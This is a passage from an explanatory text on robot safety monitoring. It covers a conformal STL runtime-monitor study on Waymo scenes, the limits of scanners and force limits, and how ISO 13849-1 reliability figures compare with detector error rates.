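In *Vision-Based Runtime Monitoring under Varying Specifications using Semantic Latent Representations*, Hoxha, Schön and colleagues (2026) keep hand-written predicates but avoid training a new monitor for every rule. They use signal temporal logic, in which a predicate is a number that is positive when the condition holds. For ¬near(person), the number would be the distance to the closest person minus 1.5 m. The value of "always during the last five steps" is then the smallest of the five numbers from those steps.

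A neural network estimates the numbers from images. One version estimates and stores seven current values, which the software combines over time. The other directly estimates 70 results, namely "always" and "eventually" for each of the seven predicates over five lengths of time. The software can then evaluate any rule that joins these results with "and" and "or", without training the network further.

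To allow for errors, the monitor subtracts a margin from each estimate. This builds on conformal runtime verification, which Lindemann, Qin and colleagues used in *Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification* (2023) to predict whether a system will break its rule. With an estimated distance of 2.6 m and a margin of 0.6 m, the result is 2.6 − 1.5 − 0.6 = 0.5, and the verdict is "safe". At 1.9 m, the result would be −0.2 and the verdict "uncertain". The monitor has no "violated" verdict.

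The margin in the first version has to cover the worst of many separate errors, so it grows with the length of time a rule applies to. In a simulated crossing with pedestrians, for a rule about the current step and the previous 16, the margin was 2.25 in the first version and 0.56 in the second. For a rule about two steps, the first version had the smaller margin, 0.21 compared with 0.33.

The researchers then used 567 recorded traffic scenes from Waymo, with a 90% guarantee for a randomly chosen moment. The table gives the results of the 70-output version for three safety-critical predicates, each required to hold for five steps.

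| Rule | Steps at which it held | Steps called safe | Broken steps wrongly called safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicate A | 96% | 85.0% | 31.9% |
| Predicate B | 62% | 32.6% | 7.4% |
| Predicate C | 40% | 21.2% | 2.0% |
| All three | 34% | 2.6% | 0.2% |

For predicate A, the monitor labeled almost a third of the violations safe, yet the 90% guarantee held. The guarantee allows errors on up to 10% of all steps, and only 4% of steps were violations. A monitor could miss every violation and still meet the guarantee, so "90% guaranteed" does not mean that it detects 90% of violations.

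Hoxha and colleagues also tested a stronger guarantee, which covers every moment of a scene at once. Under it, no step that violated a predicate was labelled safe, but the share of steps labelled safe fell to 52% for predicate A, 4.3% for predicate B and zero for all three predicates combined. A robot that stopped whenever the combined result was "uncertain" would therefore never move.

The researchers drew the test images as small bird's-eye views of scenes from the dataset instead of using camera images. The test therefore includes the network's errors in judging distances, but not errors caused by a camera failing to detect someone. Anyone missing from the recorded data would be missing from both the image and the reference value.

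### Sensors that need no names

Some protective devices work without labels. A laser scanner on the robot's base measures the distance to the nearest surface in each direction. A safety-rated scanner can trigger a protective stop through its own circuit if something enters a set zone, regardless of the planner's or detector's output. The beam still reflects off a person whose apron matches the wall. Limits on speed and force also apply whether or not the robot has detected anybody.

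A scanner that can't recognise people can't enforce the rule that a knife must stay 1.5 m away from them. If its stopping zone were 1.5 m, the robot would stop for the counter, the table and the drawer it is trying to reach. The zone has to shrink as the robot slows down so that it can get close to them. At 0.5 m/s the kitchen robot needs 0.275 m to react and brake, and at half that speed, with the same braking force, it needs about 0.11 m. A zone this small keeps the robot from driving into someone who is standing still, but doesn't keep a knife 1.5 m away from them.

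Such a scanner also measures only one horizontal plane, often at about shin height. It can detect a crouching person the camera misses, but not a hand reaching across the worktop. The open fridge door could block its beam as it blocks the camera's view.

Force limits assume blunt contact. A push of 20 N produces a pressure of 2 N/cm² through a flat surface of 10 cm², but 2,000 N/cm² through a knife point of 1 mm². If a protective stop cuts the power, a gripper that needs power to stay closed will drop what it is holding. The designer can avoid this by using a gripper that stays closed without power.

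### One dangerous failure per million hours

ISO 10218, revised in 2025, is the international safety standard for industrial robots and the installations built around them. Its requirements include an emergency stop, a protective stop, and a speed limit of 250 mm/s while somebody guides the robot with hand-held controls in manual reduced-speed mode. Robots that help people at home have a separate standard, ISO 13482, but the industrial one shows how engineers specify reliability.

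ISO 10218 relies on ISO 13849-1, whose current edition dates from 2023, for the reliability of safety functions, such as stopping the robot when something enters the scanner's zone. ISO 13849-1 defines five performance levels, from a to e. A function at level d must average fewer than one dangerous failure per million hours, and a function at level e fewer than one per ten million. The required level depends on how severe an injury could be, how often people are exposed, and whether they could get out of the way. The standard also sets requirements for system structure, fault detection and software development. The 2011 edition of ISO 10218 generally required level d and a structure in which no single fault disables the function. The 2025 edition sets requirements for individual safety functions.

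It is tempting to convert the hourly limit into a limit for a camera. A detector that makes ten decisions a second makes 36,000 an hour. Spread evenly, one failure per million hours allows

10⁻⁶ ÷ 36,000 ≈ 2.8 × 10⁻¹¹

failures per decision, or about 3 in 100 billion. A detector that is 99.9% accurate per frame makes 36 million times as many errors, but the two numbers measure different things.

Many errors in individual frames are harmless, and the next frame may correct a miss in time, since it arrives a tenth of a second later. But a single run of misses that lasts a whole encounter can injure someone, and per-frame accuracy doesn't show whether errors are scattered or consecutive.

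In ISO 13849-1, a "dangerous failure" means that a fault, such as a stuck relay, has left the safety function unable to work. A dangerous error in a label is also different, because a detector can overlook a crouching person while every part works as designed. A low rate of hardware faults therefore doesn't indicate how often such errors happen.

Counting dangerous encounters per hour gives a fairer comparison. Suppose again that the robot carries a knife past someone three times a day and misses the person throughout the encounter with probability 0.001. It would then average 0.003 dangerous encounters a day, or 1.25 × 10⁻⁴ an hour, which is 125 times the limit of one per million hours. To meet the limit, the robot could miss the person in at most 8 of every million encounters. By the 3/n rule, showing this would take 375,000 independent test encounters without a miss. Collecting that many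 in normal use would take one robot three million hours, or about 340 years.

### Tea over a laptop

Suppose the robot carries a full cup of tea across the desk, above an open laptop. Nobody is in the scanner's zone, the arm hits nothing, and the speed and force stay within their limits. If the cup tips, the tea can ruin the laptop even though every protective device has worked correctly. To prevent this, the system needs labels for the cup, its contents and the laptop, and any of those labels can be wrong.

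| Hazard | Effect of scanner, speed limit and force limit | Labels still needed |
|---|---|---|
| Driving into someone who is standing still | Stop the robot in time if the scanner's beam reaches them | None |
| Holding a knife beside a person | Slow the blade down | holding(knife), near(person) |
| Carrying tea over a laptop | None | holding(cup), empty(cup), above(laptop) |
| Turning on the stove with no extinguisher in reach | None | The extinguisher's presence and position |

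A simple object can sometimes make a label unnecessary. A cup with a tight lid protects the laptop even if the robot never recognises the laptop, and a knife block on the robot's base keeps the blade covered while the robot drives.
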